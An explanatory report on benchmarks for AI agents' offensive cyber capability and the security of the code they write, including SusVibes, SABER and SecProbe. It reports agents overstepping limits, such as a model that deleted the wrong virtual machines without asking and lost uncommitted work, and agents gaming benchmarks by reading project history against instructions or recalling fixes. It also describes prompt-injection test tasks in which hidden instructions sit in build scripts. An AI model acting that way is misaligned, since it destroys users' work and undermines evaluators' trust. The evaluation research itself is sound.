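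Until September 2026, OpenAI used CVE-Bench as a test for High, alongside a set of hacking puzzles. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems. The model had to probe each website from outside, without a description of the flaw or the application's source code. OpenAI averaged the success rate of single attempts over three runs. It wanted to know whether a model could find the flaws consistently, because its experts considered them fairly straightforward and an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect.

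These choices affected the scores in different directions. The applications are open-source, so a real attacker could have read the code that OpenAI withheld. But the flaws were two years old, and a model might have remembered them. OpenAI kept using version 1.0 of the benchmark after its creators had corrected it, which kept the scores comparable with those of earlier models but left the original faults in place. The six missing tasks matter less, since failing all of them would have lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 90% to 76.5%.

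OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached Critical by having it look for new vulnerabilities rather than using known ones. In this internal evaluation, called VulnLMP, the model spent days searching current, widely used software, including browsers. Sol found credible memory errors and turned some of them into partial attacks, but never produced a complete attack. Its main weakness was judging which leads were worth pursuing. OpenAI concluded that Sol was High but not Critical, and listed ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro as informational only.

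On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability for its next model, Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was part of the case, but the most relevant evidence came from tests on software with no known flaw to reproduce. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release, and Astra adapted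 the attack to that release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

This is strong evidence that Astra can develop serious zero-day exploits by itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so for "many" critical systems, since OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in these tests. OpenAI has also withheld the names of the products to protect their users, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

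Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for OpenAI, provides a partial check in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The paper describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws or set route to success. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

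The two sets of results may differ because the test conditions did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had web access and could split the work among up to 64 copies, while Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet. For a company deciding on safeguards, one convincing success matters more than failures under less favourable conditions. OpenAI was therefore probably right to act on its own stronger result, given the harm that a wrongly released model could do.

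The targets in open-ended tests change, a drawback that mined benchmarks avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges in July and 34 of 226 in September. Irregular could compare Sol and Astra fairly only by running both on the same set of challenges.

### What known flaws leave untested

Known vulnerabilities directly test whether an agent can turn a patch into an exploit. Attackers routinely study new patches to work out how to attack systems that have not installed them, and an agent with this ability makes that work faster. Even in 2025, GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym rose from 9.4% to 17.1% when it received the crash report and the patch as well as the description of the vulnerability. Old vulnerabilities are much less direct evidence of whether an agent can attack up-to-date systems.

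How people found the old flaws determines which skills a benchmark can measure. CyberGym includes only flaws that a sanitizer can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Three kinds of crash account for 60% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues defend this focus by noting that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But CyberGym could not include the missing permission check that let the wrong person delete data through the WordPress plugin, or pac4j's acceptance of unsigned tokens, because neither flaw makes a program crash.

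The memory errors that fuzzers find may also be less dangerous than those people find. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks, agents succeeded more often on flaws that people reported than on those a fuzzer found. Wang, Schiller and colleagues think this is because people tend to report bugs with a clear security impact, while fuzzers produce many crashes that are hard to exploit. A model could therefore do poorly on a benchmark built from fuzzer-found flaws and still be good at exploiting the flaws that matter most.

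Every CyberGym task also contains a flaw, and the agent normally knows roughly where it is. A real attacker has to choose where to look and when to give up on code that may have no flaws. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description of the flaw, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.5%, but each task still contained a flaw to find. A benchmark in which all the code is flawed can't measure how much time an agent wastes on false leads in sound code. Wasting time on false leads was GPT-5.6 Sol's main weakness in VulnLMP.

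No score on a set of known vulnerabilities would have predicted how Mythos Preview did on curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, the model reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. Curl's developers had already used several AI tools to look for flaws, so there may have been little left to find.

Nobody defends the targets in CyberGym or CVE-Bench. An agent can crash a CyberGym program repeatedly, or send a CVE-Bench site thousands of suspicious requests, without anyone blocking it or repairing the flaw. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts. Because the simulation was simpler than a real company's network, the institute concluded only that Sol could attack small, weakly secured networks that it had already entered.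 OpenAI indirectly allowed for detection in CVE-Bench by requiring consistent success. Evaluators could measure detection more directly by adding ordinary monitoring software to the target and counting the alarms an agent sets off before it succeeds.

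## Whether agents repeat developers' security mistakes

Evaluators can also use a project's past vulnerabilities to test how securely an agent writes code. They remove the vulnerable part of the project, ask an agent to write a replacement from a description, and check whether the new code has the same flaw. This matters for "vibe coding", in which users describe the software they want and accept an agent's code with little or no review.

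### How SusVibes builds a task

Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, SusVibes, in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). They started with more than 20,000 commits that fixed vulnerabilities, about 3,000 of them in Python. They kept only the Python fixes that also changed the project's tests, because the new tests probably detect the flaw.

One of the tasks comes from Wagtail, a system for managing websites. Its link_entity function turns the links that editors add to a page into HTML. The function used to copy each external link's address without checking it, so someone with an editor's account could enter an address made of "javascript:" followed by code, which would run in the browser of anyone who clicked the link. The developers fixed this by allowing only safe types of address.

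Zhao and colleagues turn a fix into a task by going back to the commit just before it, when the feature worked but was vulnerable. An AI agent then deletes the whole feature, not just the faulty lines. The agent being tested therefore has to write about 172 lines, although the average fix changed about 30.

Another agent reads the deleted code and writes a GitHub-style issue requesting the missing feature. It sees only the vulnerable version, so it can't give away the fix, and its instructions forbid any mention of security. A third agent compares the request with the repaired feature line by line. If the repaired code does something that the request neither asks for nor implies, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

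Finally, Zhao and colleagues run three versions of the project against two sets of tests. They keep the task only if the results match this table.

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

### Most of the working code was insecure

The 2025 preprint had 200 tasks from 108 projects, covering 77 types of security weakness (CWEs). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most working code when it ran in SWE-agent, an open-source program that lets a language model edit and run a project. Its solutions passed the functional tests on 61% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 10.5%.

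The final version, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests 12 combinations of model and agent software on 186 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent produced working code for 106 tasks (57%), but 84 of those solutions (79%) failed the security tests, so only 22 tasks (11.8%) had code that was both working and secure. The average combination wrote working and secure code for fewer than 10% of tasks.

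Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, reran four of the preprint's combinations. For Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, it measured a functional score of 55% and a security score of 7.5%, compared with 61% and 10.5% in the preprint, so differences of a few points between agents may not be meaningful. Compagna (2026) reports in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that by April 2026 the best functional score had risen to 84.4%, but the best security score was only 17.3%. He concluded that agents were not getting better at writing safe code.

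That conclusion soon went out of date. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported that 87.2% of Claude Fable 5.1's solutions worked and 37.4% both worked and passed the security tests. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly lower, according to *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). Security has improved, but more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions still failed the security tests.

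### Reminders and hints

Every SusVibes prompt ends with a general reminder to follow good security practice. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues tested whether more specific help would improve Claude Sonnet 4's results with SWE-agent.

| Help given | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 61.0% | 10.5% |
| Agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 52.5% | 9.5% |
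| Prompt names the actual type of weakness | 56.0% | 10.5% |

The hints made some insecure solutions secure but also led the agent to break features it had previously got right, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the final version, hints raised the security score by about three points and lowered the functional score by up to seven points. The security gain is small, but it is about a quarter of the agent's 11.8% security score without hints.

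These results do not show that security reminders are useless, because the agents in the comparison group had already received one. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with and without a reminder. It has 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and its normal prompts never mention security. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for code that both works and is secure from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. The three models that benefited wrote about as much working code as before.

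A reminder helps much more with some flaws than with others. When reminded, those three models wrote working, secure code on about half of the tasks involving memory errors, but they still did very badly on tasks where the code could reveal private information. Wu and colleagues point out that a careful programmer checks the size of an array out of habit. Deciding which data to hide, however, requires knowing who will use the software and who might attack it, and neither is included in the request.

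### Tests for one known flaw

The security tests in SusVibes come from the developers' fix, so they check for the flaw the developers found. The average task has 3.7 security tests and 68.8 functional tests. An agent could handle Wagtail's links safely but introduce a different vulnerability in the same function, and its solution would still count as secure.

The problem is more severe when the security test is a single input. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) took 318 flaws in C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz and removed the code around each fix. The agent fills the gap, and its code counts as secure if the input that used to crash the program no longer does. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, wrote working code for 76.4% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 53.5%. About 70% of its working code was secure by this measure, compared with 21% for Claude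 Sonnet 4 on SusVibes.

This doesn't mean o3 is the safer programmer. SecRepoBench tasks involve writing a small piece of one function and mostly cover memory errors, which agents handle relatively well. An agent's code might also contain a slightly different form of the same flaw that the saved input doesn't trigger.

Security tests can also be too strict. Compagna found that some SusVibes tasks have security tests requiring details an agent would be very unlikely to guess, and he leaves those tasks out of the scores. His percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, which suggests he excluded about 21 of the original 200. This changes the main result very little, since even if Claude Sonnet 4 failed all 21 in the preprint, excluding them would raise its security score only from 10.5% to 11.7%.

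The grading program had a different fault. As Compagna (2026) explains in *Recall, not reasoning*, it counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. In a task from the image library Pillow, the program allowed three failures because some tests were expected to fail. It therefore recorded an agent's solution as secure when the solution failed two tests, including the task's only security test. The SusVibes team has since released a stronger version of the dataset.

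Wu and colleagues found that many tests in CVE-Factory, the collection that supplied most of LSCBench's vulnerabilities, searched the text of the code instead of running it, so an agent could sometimes pass a security test by adding a particular comment. Security experts, with help from an AI agent, rewrote the tests for every vulnerability they selected. To check the new tests, Wu and colleagues pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which have no effect when the program runs, and confirmed that the security test still failed. On the new tests, six recent models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

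### A model wrote the requests

Claude Sonnet 4 deleted the features for SusVibes, wrote the requests and checked them. It was also one of the models tested, and it produced the most working code. A model may follow requests more easily if it wrote them, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this by having another model write the requests. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Max to write their requests, and it finished in the middle of the six models they tested. That is mildly reassuring, although Qwen3.8-Max might have finished lower on requests from another model.

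The rule against mentioning security is also hard to enforce. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show a request to add "a secure repo cloning method" to GitPython, a library for working with Git. LSCBench has a stronger check. Five experts review every clause for anything that reveals the fix or pushes the agent towards the vulnerable design.

Even a neutral request does not recreate the conditions the original developers worked under. They may have discussed the feature with colleagues, known who would use it, or worked to a deadline. No programmer had received the requests, which the model wrote years after many of the features were built. The preprint of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* nonetheless describes the tasks as ones that, "when given to human programmers, led to vulnerable implementations". The final version says, more accurately, that human programmers "committed vulnerable implementations".

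### Remembered fixes and remembered flaws

SusVibes tasks come from public projects, and each test environment originally included the project's full history. When Endor Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 with SWE-agent, the agent used that history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite an instruction not to. Endor Labs then tightened its instructions and started removing such solutions from its scores. By June 2026, the main problem was agents recalling fixes from memory, which accounted for 137 of the 182 cases of cheating Endor Labs had confirmed. In some of these cases, agents reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word, or cited CVE numbers that were not in the prompt.

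Counting remembered solutions as failures changes which model ranks first on security. Claude Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% before this adjustment, but Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4% to 32.4% after it. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a model could have worked out the answer to a task even if it remembered the solution. Cursor's comparison of open and sealed environments suggested that agents could have solved most of the tasks where they copied a fix without copying it.

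Memorization can also make an agent's code less secure. The vulnerable version of a feature may have been public for years before the fix, so it may appear many times in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues had experts examine 20 failed runs from each of six models. Claude Fable 5 most often reproduced the project's original code, including the vulnerability, word for word. GPT-5.6 Sol often did the same, and sometimes replaced a strict check with a looser one.

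Contamination therefore does not always raise a security score. If an evaluator corrects for remembered fixes but not remembered flaws, the score will underestimate how securely the agent writes unfamiliar code. Shen and colleagues tried to reduce both effects by renaming a variable in each task. Models had sometimes repeated the developers' vulnerable or repaired code exactly, and the researchers no longer saw this after the change. However, memory can also influence code in less obvious ways.

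### Copying flaws from nearby code

An agent can repeat a flaw without remembering it if the project contains another example of it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task twice and changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure.

The researchers started from CyberGym's 1,507 flaws and kept the 804 that developers had fixed within one function. In 253 of those cases, the project had similar code elsewhere. After reviewing about 50 by hand, they turned 20 into pairs of tasks. In one pair, a neighbouring file handles similar data, and only its secure version checks that the data fits in the space reserved for it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the neighbouring file both times, and included the check in its own code only when the file had it.

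Each of five models attempted every task five times. A run succeeded if the project compiled and the input that had triggered the original flaw no longer triggered it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of runs when the nearby code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. This gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five models, and the smallest was 25 points.

These are large effects, but the experiment used only 20 tasks, all of which had similar code for the agent to copy. It also compared projects where that code was always secure with projects where it was always insecure, while a real project may contain both. Sun and colleagues found a much smaller average gap of 7.8 points when three models wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they did not need to read.

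Instructions changed how much the agents copied. When Sun and colleagues told them to follow the project's style, which is a common request, the gap on the C and C++ tasks grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about bugs in existing code, or a general security reminder, reduced it to between 11 and 32. In the web tasks, agents were also less likely to copy good practices when warned about bugs than when told to follow the project's style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell safe examples from unsafe ones.

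The agents often knew enough to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked three models to review vulnerable code the models had just written, they identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Asking agents to review their work before they finish might therefore prevent many of these flaws, though Sun and colleagues did not test whether the agents could repair them.

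SusVibes deletes only the feature the agent is asked to write, so any similar mistakes elsewhere in the project remain for the agent to copy. Agents' low security scores may therefore partly reflect the surrounding code. Two agents could also get different scores because one reads more of the project than the other.

### Returning to the original mistake

If the surrounding code affects the result, it matters which version of the project the agent receives. SusVibes uses the version from just before the fix, but the developers may have introduced the flaw years earlier, when the project looked quite different. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent the project as it stood just before the flaw was introduced. It was previously called SecureAgentBench and has 105 tasks based on memory errors in C and C++ projects.

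Chen, Huang and colleagues started with 4,993 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found. They used SZZ, which traces the lines deleted by a fix back to earlier commits, to find commits that might have introduced each flaw. This gave usable candidates for 1,632 vulnerabilities. Much as in SecPRBench, they then ran the input that triggers each flaw on the code from before the candidate commit, after it and after the fix. Only 254 vulnerabilities passed, and further checks reduced these to 105.

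This greatly reduces the risk of choosing the wrong commit but makes the sample less representative. SZZ can't trace fixes that only add lines, so the benchmark probably under-represents missing checks. It also excludes very complex cases.

A language model writes the request from the original commit and related discussion, without mentioning security. The agent's code must behave the same as the developers' original code on the project's tests, but without the flaw. Chen, Huang and colleagues also look for new flaws with Semgrep, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent, wrote working code for 49 tasks (46.7%), and 25 of those solutions (23.8% of all tasks) passed both security checks.

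Semgrep looks for flaws beyond the known one, but many of its warnings are wrong. The researchers examined 120 pieces of code it had flagged and found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were fine. The wrong warnings have a modest effect on the overall scores, because on average only 4.9% of agents' solutions worked, avoided the original flaw and received a new warning.

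Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers'. The 4.9% fell to 2.6% when they excluded warnings that the developers' version would also have received. They infer that human developers introduce fewer security problems, but they counted only warnings that appear only in the agents' code. A fair comparison would also count warnings that appear only in the developers' code.

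### Are agents worse than the developers?

In the conference version of *SecureVibeBench* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks did not allow a fair comparison between humans and agents because they did not recreate the situations in which developers introduced flaws. Recreating those situations makes the tasks more comparable, but the comparison is still unfair because the researchers chose only tasks where a developer had made a mistake.

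The original developers therefore score zero on security in both SusVibes and SecureVibeBench, no matter how careful they usually were. Accepted patches create the opposite bias, giving the later fix a score of 100%. Neither figure measures how often human programmers write secure code.

Suppose developers add 1,000 features to a group of projects and 20 of them turn out to be insecure. An evaluator makes a benchmark from those 20, and an agent writes four securely and 16 insecurely.

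The agent's 80% rate of insecure code isn't directly comparable with the developers' 2%, because the 80% covers only the 20 features where developers went wrong and the 2% covers all 1,000. With the same benchmark score, the agent could be slightly safer than the developers or much less safe, depending on how many of the other 980 features it wrote securely. If it wrote them all securely, it would have 16 insecure features in total, or 1.6%. If it made security mistakes in 10% of them, it would have 114, or 11.4%.

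The agent wrote four of the 20 features securely and the developers wrote none, but this doesn't show that the agent is better, either. A second group of equally careful developers would probably also write some of the 20 securely. How many depends on why the original developers made their mistakes. Each row of this table describes a situation in which developers would write about 20 out of 1,000 features insecurely.

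| Why the 20 features were insecure | Secure versions expected from new developers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Bad luck: every feature had a 2% risk | 19.6 |
| 40 difficult features each had a 50% risk, and the rest had none | 10 |
| 20 features would catch out every developer | 0 |

The agent's four secure features would be a poor result in the first two situations and a good one in the third, but its score doesn't show which situation applies.

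For the same reason, the SusVibes results can't show how much of agents' everyday code is insecure. In *Is AI Coding Safe?*, Compagna says that about 83% of the code the best agents generate in realistic development tasks contains vulnerabilities. The tasks are realistic in many ways, but they all involve features where a developer had already introduced a flaw. The results do show that agents often repeat the developer's mistake when they write working code for such features.

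To compare agents with developers in general, an evaluator would have to choose features without knowing whether the original code was secure. Vulnerabilities are rare, so a simple random sample would have to be large. If developers introduced vulnerabilities in 2% of features and an agent did so in 4%, the evaluator would need about 1,100 features from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

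It takes less work to keep the 20 known cases and add a random sample of 100 from the other 980. If the agent's code is insecure in five of those 100, the estimate for the 980 is about 49 insecure features. Adding the 16 from the benchmark gives 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 13%. The agent would therefore appear to be worse than the developers.

This estimate is fair only if the evaluator searches as hard for flaws in the developers' code as in the agent's. Some of the other 980 features may have flaws that nobody has reported. If reviewers also found flaws in five of the developers' 100 features, the developers' estimated total would rise from 20 to 69, and the agent would no longer look worse. The reviewers should therefore examine both sets of code without knowing who wrote them. This would take a lot of work, because they would have no earlier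 fixes to supply the security tests.

Evaluators could give existing SusVibes requests to programmers who do not know the projects, with the same starting code and security reminder as the agents, and grade everyone with the same tests. This would show whether agents or people do better on features that a developer has already implemented insecurely, but not which of them writes safer code overall.

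## Comparison with purpose-built task suites

A commit records how a project's files changed, but not the commands an agent ran, the permissions it used, or the files it deleted and then restored. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes an internal session in which a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work may have been lost. Uncommitted work never reaches the project's history, so nobody could mine a task from this incident. Evaluators have to construct the situation themselves to test this kind of conduct.

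### SABER's constructed workspaces

*SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) tests coding agents in 716 small artificial projects, each containing a hazard. In 289 tasks, the project contains hidden malicious instructions, for instance in a build script. In 241, the user's request sounds reasonable, but a file in the project shows that carrying it out would be unsafe. Resetting a database, for example, is routine during development but catastrophic on a live service. The other 186 tasks can be done in a risky way or a safer one, with no attacker involved.

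Some of the task ideas came from public vulnerability reports about AI coding tools, and others from earlier safety benchmarks and everyday development work. Hu and colleagues used the reports to learn what can go wrong and did not reproduce the vulnerable software, so the tasks have no historical originals.

In one task, the user asks the agent to deal with old files from a project called web-preview, which shares a cache with two other projects. One of the agent's tools moves only web-preview's files into quarantine. Another is quicker but empties the whole cache. Programmers normally keep caches out of Git, so a commit would look the same whichever tool the agent used.

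A program marks a run as a harmful violation if the agent does something the task's designers listed as harmful, such as emptying the cache, or breaks a general rule, such as the one against sending out sensitive data. A language model then looks for harm that fixed rules miss, such as innocent-looking steps that combine to cause damage, or advice to the user to run a dangerous command. The language model can add violations but can't remove any that the program found. Combining the graders this way catches more real violations but also produces more false alarms, because a mistake by either one is enough to mark a safe run as harmful. Hu and colleagues checked a random 20% of the runs that the language model had judged and reported strong agreement.

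An agent can't do well by refusing everything. If it refuses when it could have proceeded safely, the run counts as "incapable", along with runs in which the agent failed. The main score is the share of the remaining runs that contain a violation.

| Model | Hidden instructions | Risky shortcut | Warning in the project | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 54.7% |
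| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 60.6% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5 | 63.7% | 66.3% | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 75.9% | 91.9% | 84.7% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of 13 models, but nearly all of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from resisting hidden instructions. The two models performed about the same on tasks with no attacker. Training a model to ignore malicious text evidently doesn't stop it from choosing a destructive shortcut on its own.

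Excluding the incapable runs raises the rates. Opus 4.6 caused harm in about 47% of all its runs, finished the task safely in 31%, justifiably refused in about 8%, and was incapable in 14.5%. Some of the incapable runs were unnecessary refusals, which are annoying for the user but harmless.

These rates also describe only how agents behave once they encounter a trap. Most requests don't involve one, so the rates can't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models since, so the rates may no longer hold for their best agents.

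The agents often detected the danger too late. In one task, a script for updating a database contains a disguised command that deletes two tables. GPT-5.4 ran the script before reading it, then identified the data loss and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 also deleted the tables, but treated them as if they had never existed and ran the script again. A grader that read only the final messages might have given GPT-5.4 credit for caution.

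### Changes that the agent must not overwrite

OpenAI's destructive-actions test covers a narrower risk. OpenAI plants a user's changes and data in parts of the workspace where the agent is likely to run into them, and the agent has to complete a task without overwriting them. An agent that did nothing would avoid every overwrite, so OpenAI also reports how often a model both avoids overwriting and gets the task right.

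| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and got the task right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote protected work in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, an increase of about two-fifths. The combined score doesn't show this increase because Sol got the task right more often when it avoided overwriting. The increase would still matter to a user who lost work.

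The comparison may not be entirely fair to Sol. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without needing those instructions.

Evaluators can also add such complications to mined tasks, as ImpossibleBench did by altering the tests. *SWE-Touch* (2026) takes 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and edits the code on a schedule while the agent is working. Nine models attempt the tasks with and without these edits. One measure takes the tasks a model usually solves without the edits and counts how many it still solves with them. Memorised fixes and unfair tests affect both versions of a task, so comparing a model's results on the two versions should remove much of the distortion they cause.

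### SecProbe's generated vulnerabilities

Constructed tasks can also test code security. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write whole projects containing vulnerabilities. The agent being tested receives a project and a description of its intended behavior, and must find and repair the flaws without being told their number or location.

Five agents, all using GPT-5.6 Luna, build each task. One researches a type of weakness, one designs an application where it could plausibly occur, one plans the attacks and functional tests, one writes the code, and one reviews the result. A program then decides whether to accept the task. The repaired reference version must score 100 out of 100 on the hidden tests, while the vulnerable version must work normally but score between 15 and 75. The program also tests copies of the reference version, each with one protection deliberately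 weakened, and each copy must score 80 or less. A task that fails goes back for repair up to ten times before Luo and colleagues discard it.

The 353 accepted tasks cover six programming languages and 151 CWEs. Experts rated a selection of them 4.40 out of 5 overall and considered 92% suitable for the benchmark. Realism had the lowest average rating, at 4.10.

SecProbe also chooses which tasks to generate. It uses item response theory, the statistics behind adaptive exams such as the GRE, in which each answer affects which question comes next. The chance that an agent solves a task is

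P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty, and α is how sharply the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance. The task's information about the agent's ability is α²P(1 − P), which is greatest at that point. With α = 1, a task that an agent has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units of information, while one it has a 95% chance of solving provides less than 0.05.

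Luo and colleagues started with 150 tasks. After each round, they estimated every agent's ability, found the ability levels that the existing tasks measured poorly, and chose or generated tasks of about the right difficulty. They reached their target precision after 244 tasks, 29.5% fewer than the 346 needed when they generated tasks without feedback. But the adaptive method was directly optimized for that target. In a better test, on models that had played no part in building the tasks, estimating ability to a fixed precision took 140 tasks with adaptive selection, 23% fewer than the 181 needed with random selection.

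GLM-5.3 had the highest pass rate, 28.33%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 26.06%. The gap is only eight tasks, so it's unclear which of the two is better. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, which gives credit for partial repairs.

Agents could repair most flaws and still have these low pass rates, because an agent passes a task only if it gets full marks. The tasks contain 1,285 flaws, about 3.6 each. An agent with a 70% chance of repairing each flaw would fully repair 34% of projects with three flaws and 24% of those with four. The pass rate also depends on the choice of tasks, since a designer who wants to tell strong agents apart will generate tasks that those agents often fail.

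Some incomplete patches also passed the hidden tests. Luo and colleagues reviewed one patch for each task, and experts judged eight of the 100 passing patches incomplete. The true number may be higher, because experts saw a patch only if two separate judgements by GPT-5.6 Luna differed by more than 20 points. The same model had built the tasks, so it could easily have missed the same flaws in both judgements.

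### A thousand lines of code

SecProbe's projects are small, with a median of 1,009 source lines and 28 implementation files. Projects in SusVibes average about 162,000 lines and 867 files, but a few huge projects can raise an average far above the median, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference between typical projects. Comparing medians is fairer, and CyberGym's median project has nearly 400 times as many lines as SecProbe's.

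The flaws are also close together, with about one every 280 lines in a project of median size with an average number of flaws. An agent could read all of that code and treat everything as suspicious, which would be infeasible in a project as large as those in CyberGym. SecProbe can therefore show whether an agent recognises and repairs a flaw, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent could find one in a large project.

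### What evaluators gain and lose by constructing tasks

The designer of a task suite knows where the planted flaws are. This is why Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels in their sample of Juliet's generated programs, although nearly half the labels in their BigVul sample were wrong. But code written by a language model may also contain accidental flaws that the designer doesn't know about, and an agent that repairs one of those gets no credit.

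Constructed tasks need a lot of correction too. Hu and colleagues revised 501 of SABER's 716 tasks during their final review, nearly always because of problems with how a task ran or was graded. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were broken, but it made that estimate after publication, so the two figures don't show which kind of task is more error-prone. The designers of a constructed task at least know what they intended, whereas an evaluator using a mined task may have to reconstruct the original intent from an old discussion.

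Constructed tasks make it easy to change one thing at a time, but evaluators can do this with mined tasks too. Chen and colleagues disguised familiar projects from SWE-bench and found that agents spent many more steps looking for the relevant code. Sun and colleagues changed only whether similar code nearby was secure. SABER would be more informative if each task also had a harmless version, such as one with a cache that only one project used. If an agent avoided the quick tool only in the dangerous version, it would have understood the situation rather than just being cautious in general.

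SecProbe can also generate tasks that no model has seen, whereas evaluators can't add newer flaws to CyberGym until somebody finds and fixes them. This advantage ends once the tasks are public, as SABER's already are. A model might also recognise a generated flaw in a new project because it resembles standard examples of its type.

Flaws mined from repository history are mistakes that real developers made, whereas SecProbe contains only flaws that GPT-5.6 Luna could think of and plant. SecProbe covers many kinds of weakness, with at most eight tasks for any one CWE, while the fuzzer-found flaws in CyberGym mostly involve a few kinds of crash. Neither mix reflects how common these flaws are in practice, and SecProbe gives rare weaknesses about as much weight as common ones.

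Constructed tasks also have a form of survivorship bias. Hu and colleagues kept a task only if the agent could work out the safe action from the files in the workspace. This makes grading fairer, but it excludes cases where the only sensible action is to ask a colleague who knows something the files don't mention.

### Recorded sessions with real users

Logs of real work include the commands that commits omit, and no designer has to imagine the situation. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each session, links it to the resulting commits, and records which lines were written by the agent and which by the person.

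Shell commands make up more than 45% of the agents' actions. Understanding existing code is the most common specific request, and users correct, reject or report problems with the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. A mined task usually involves one complete request and one patch.

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, found similar variety in 4,782 sessions from JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in these people kept switching between planning, questions, review and other work. When the researchers split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into several steps to imitate this, the cost roughly doubled but the share of tasks solved did not change consistently.

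SWE-chat also provides some evidence on security. Baumann and colleagues ran the code scanner Semgrep before and after each commit. They found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, 0.15 when the agent and the user both contributed, and 0.12 when the user wrote all of it.

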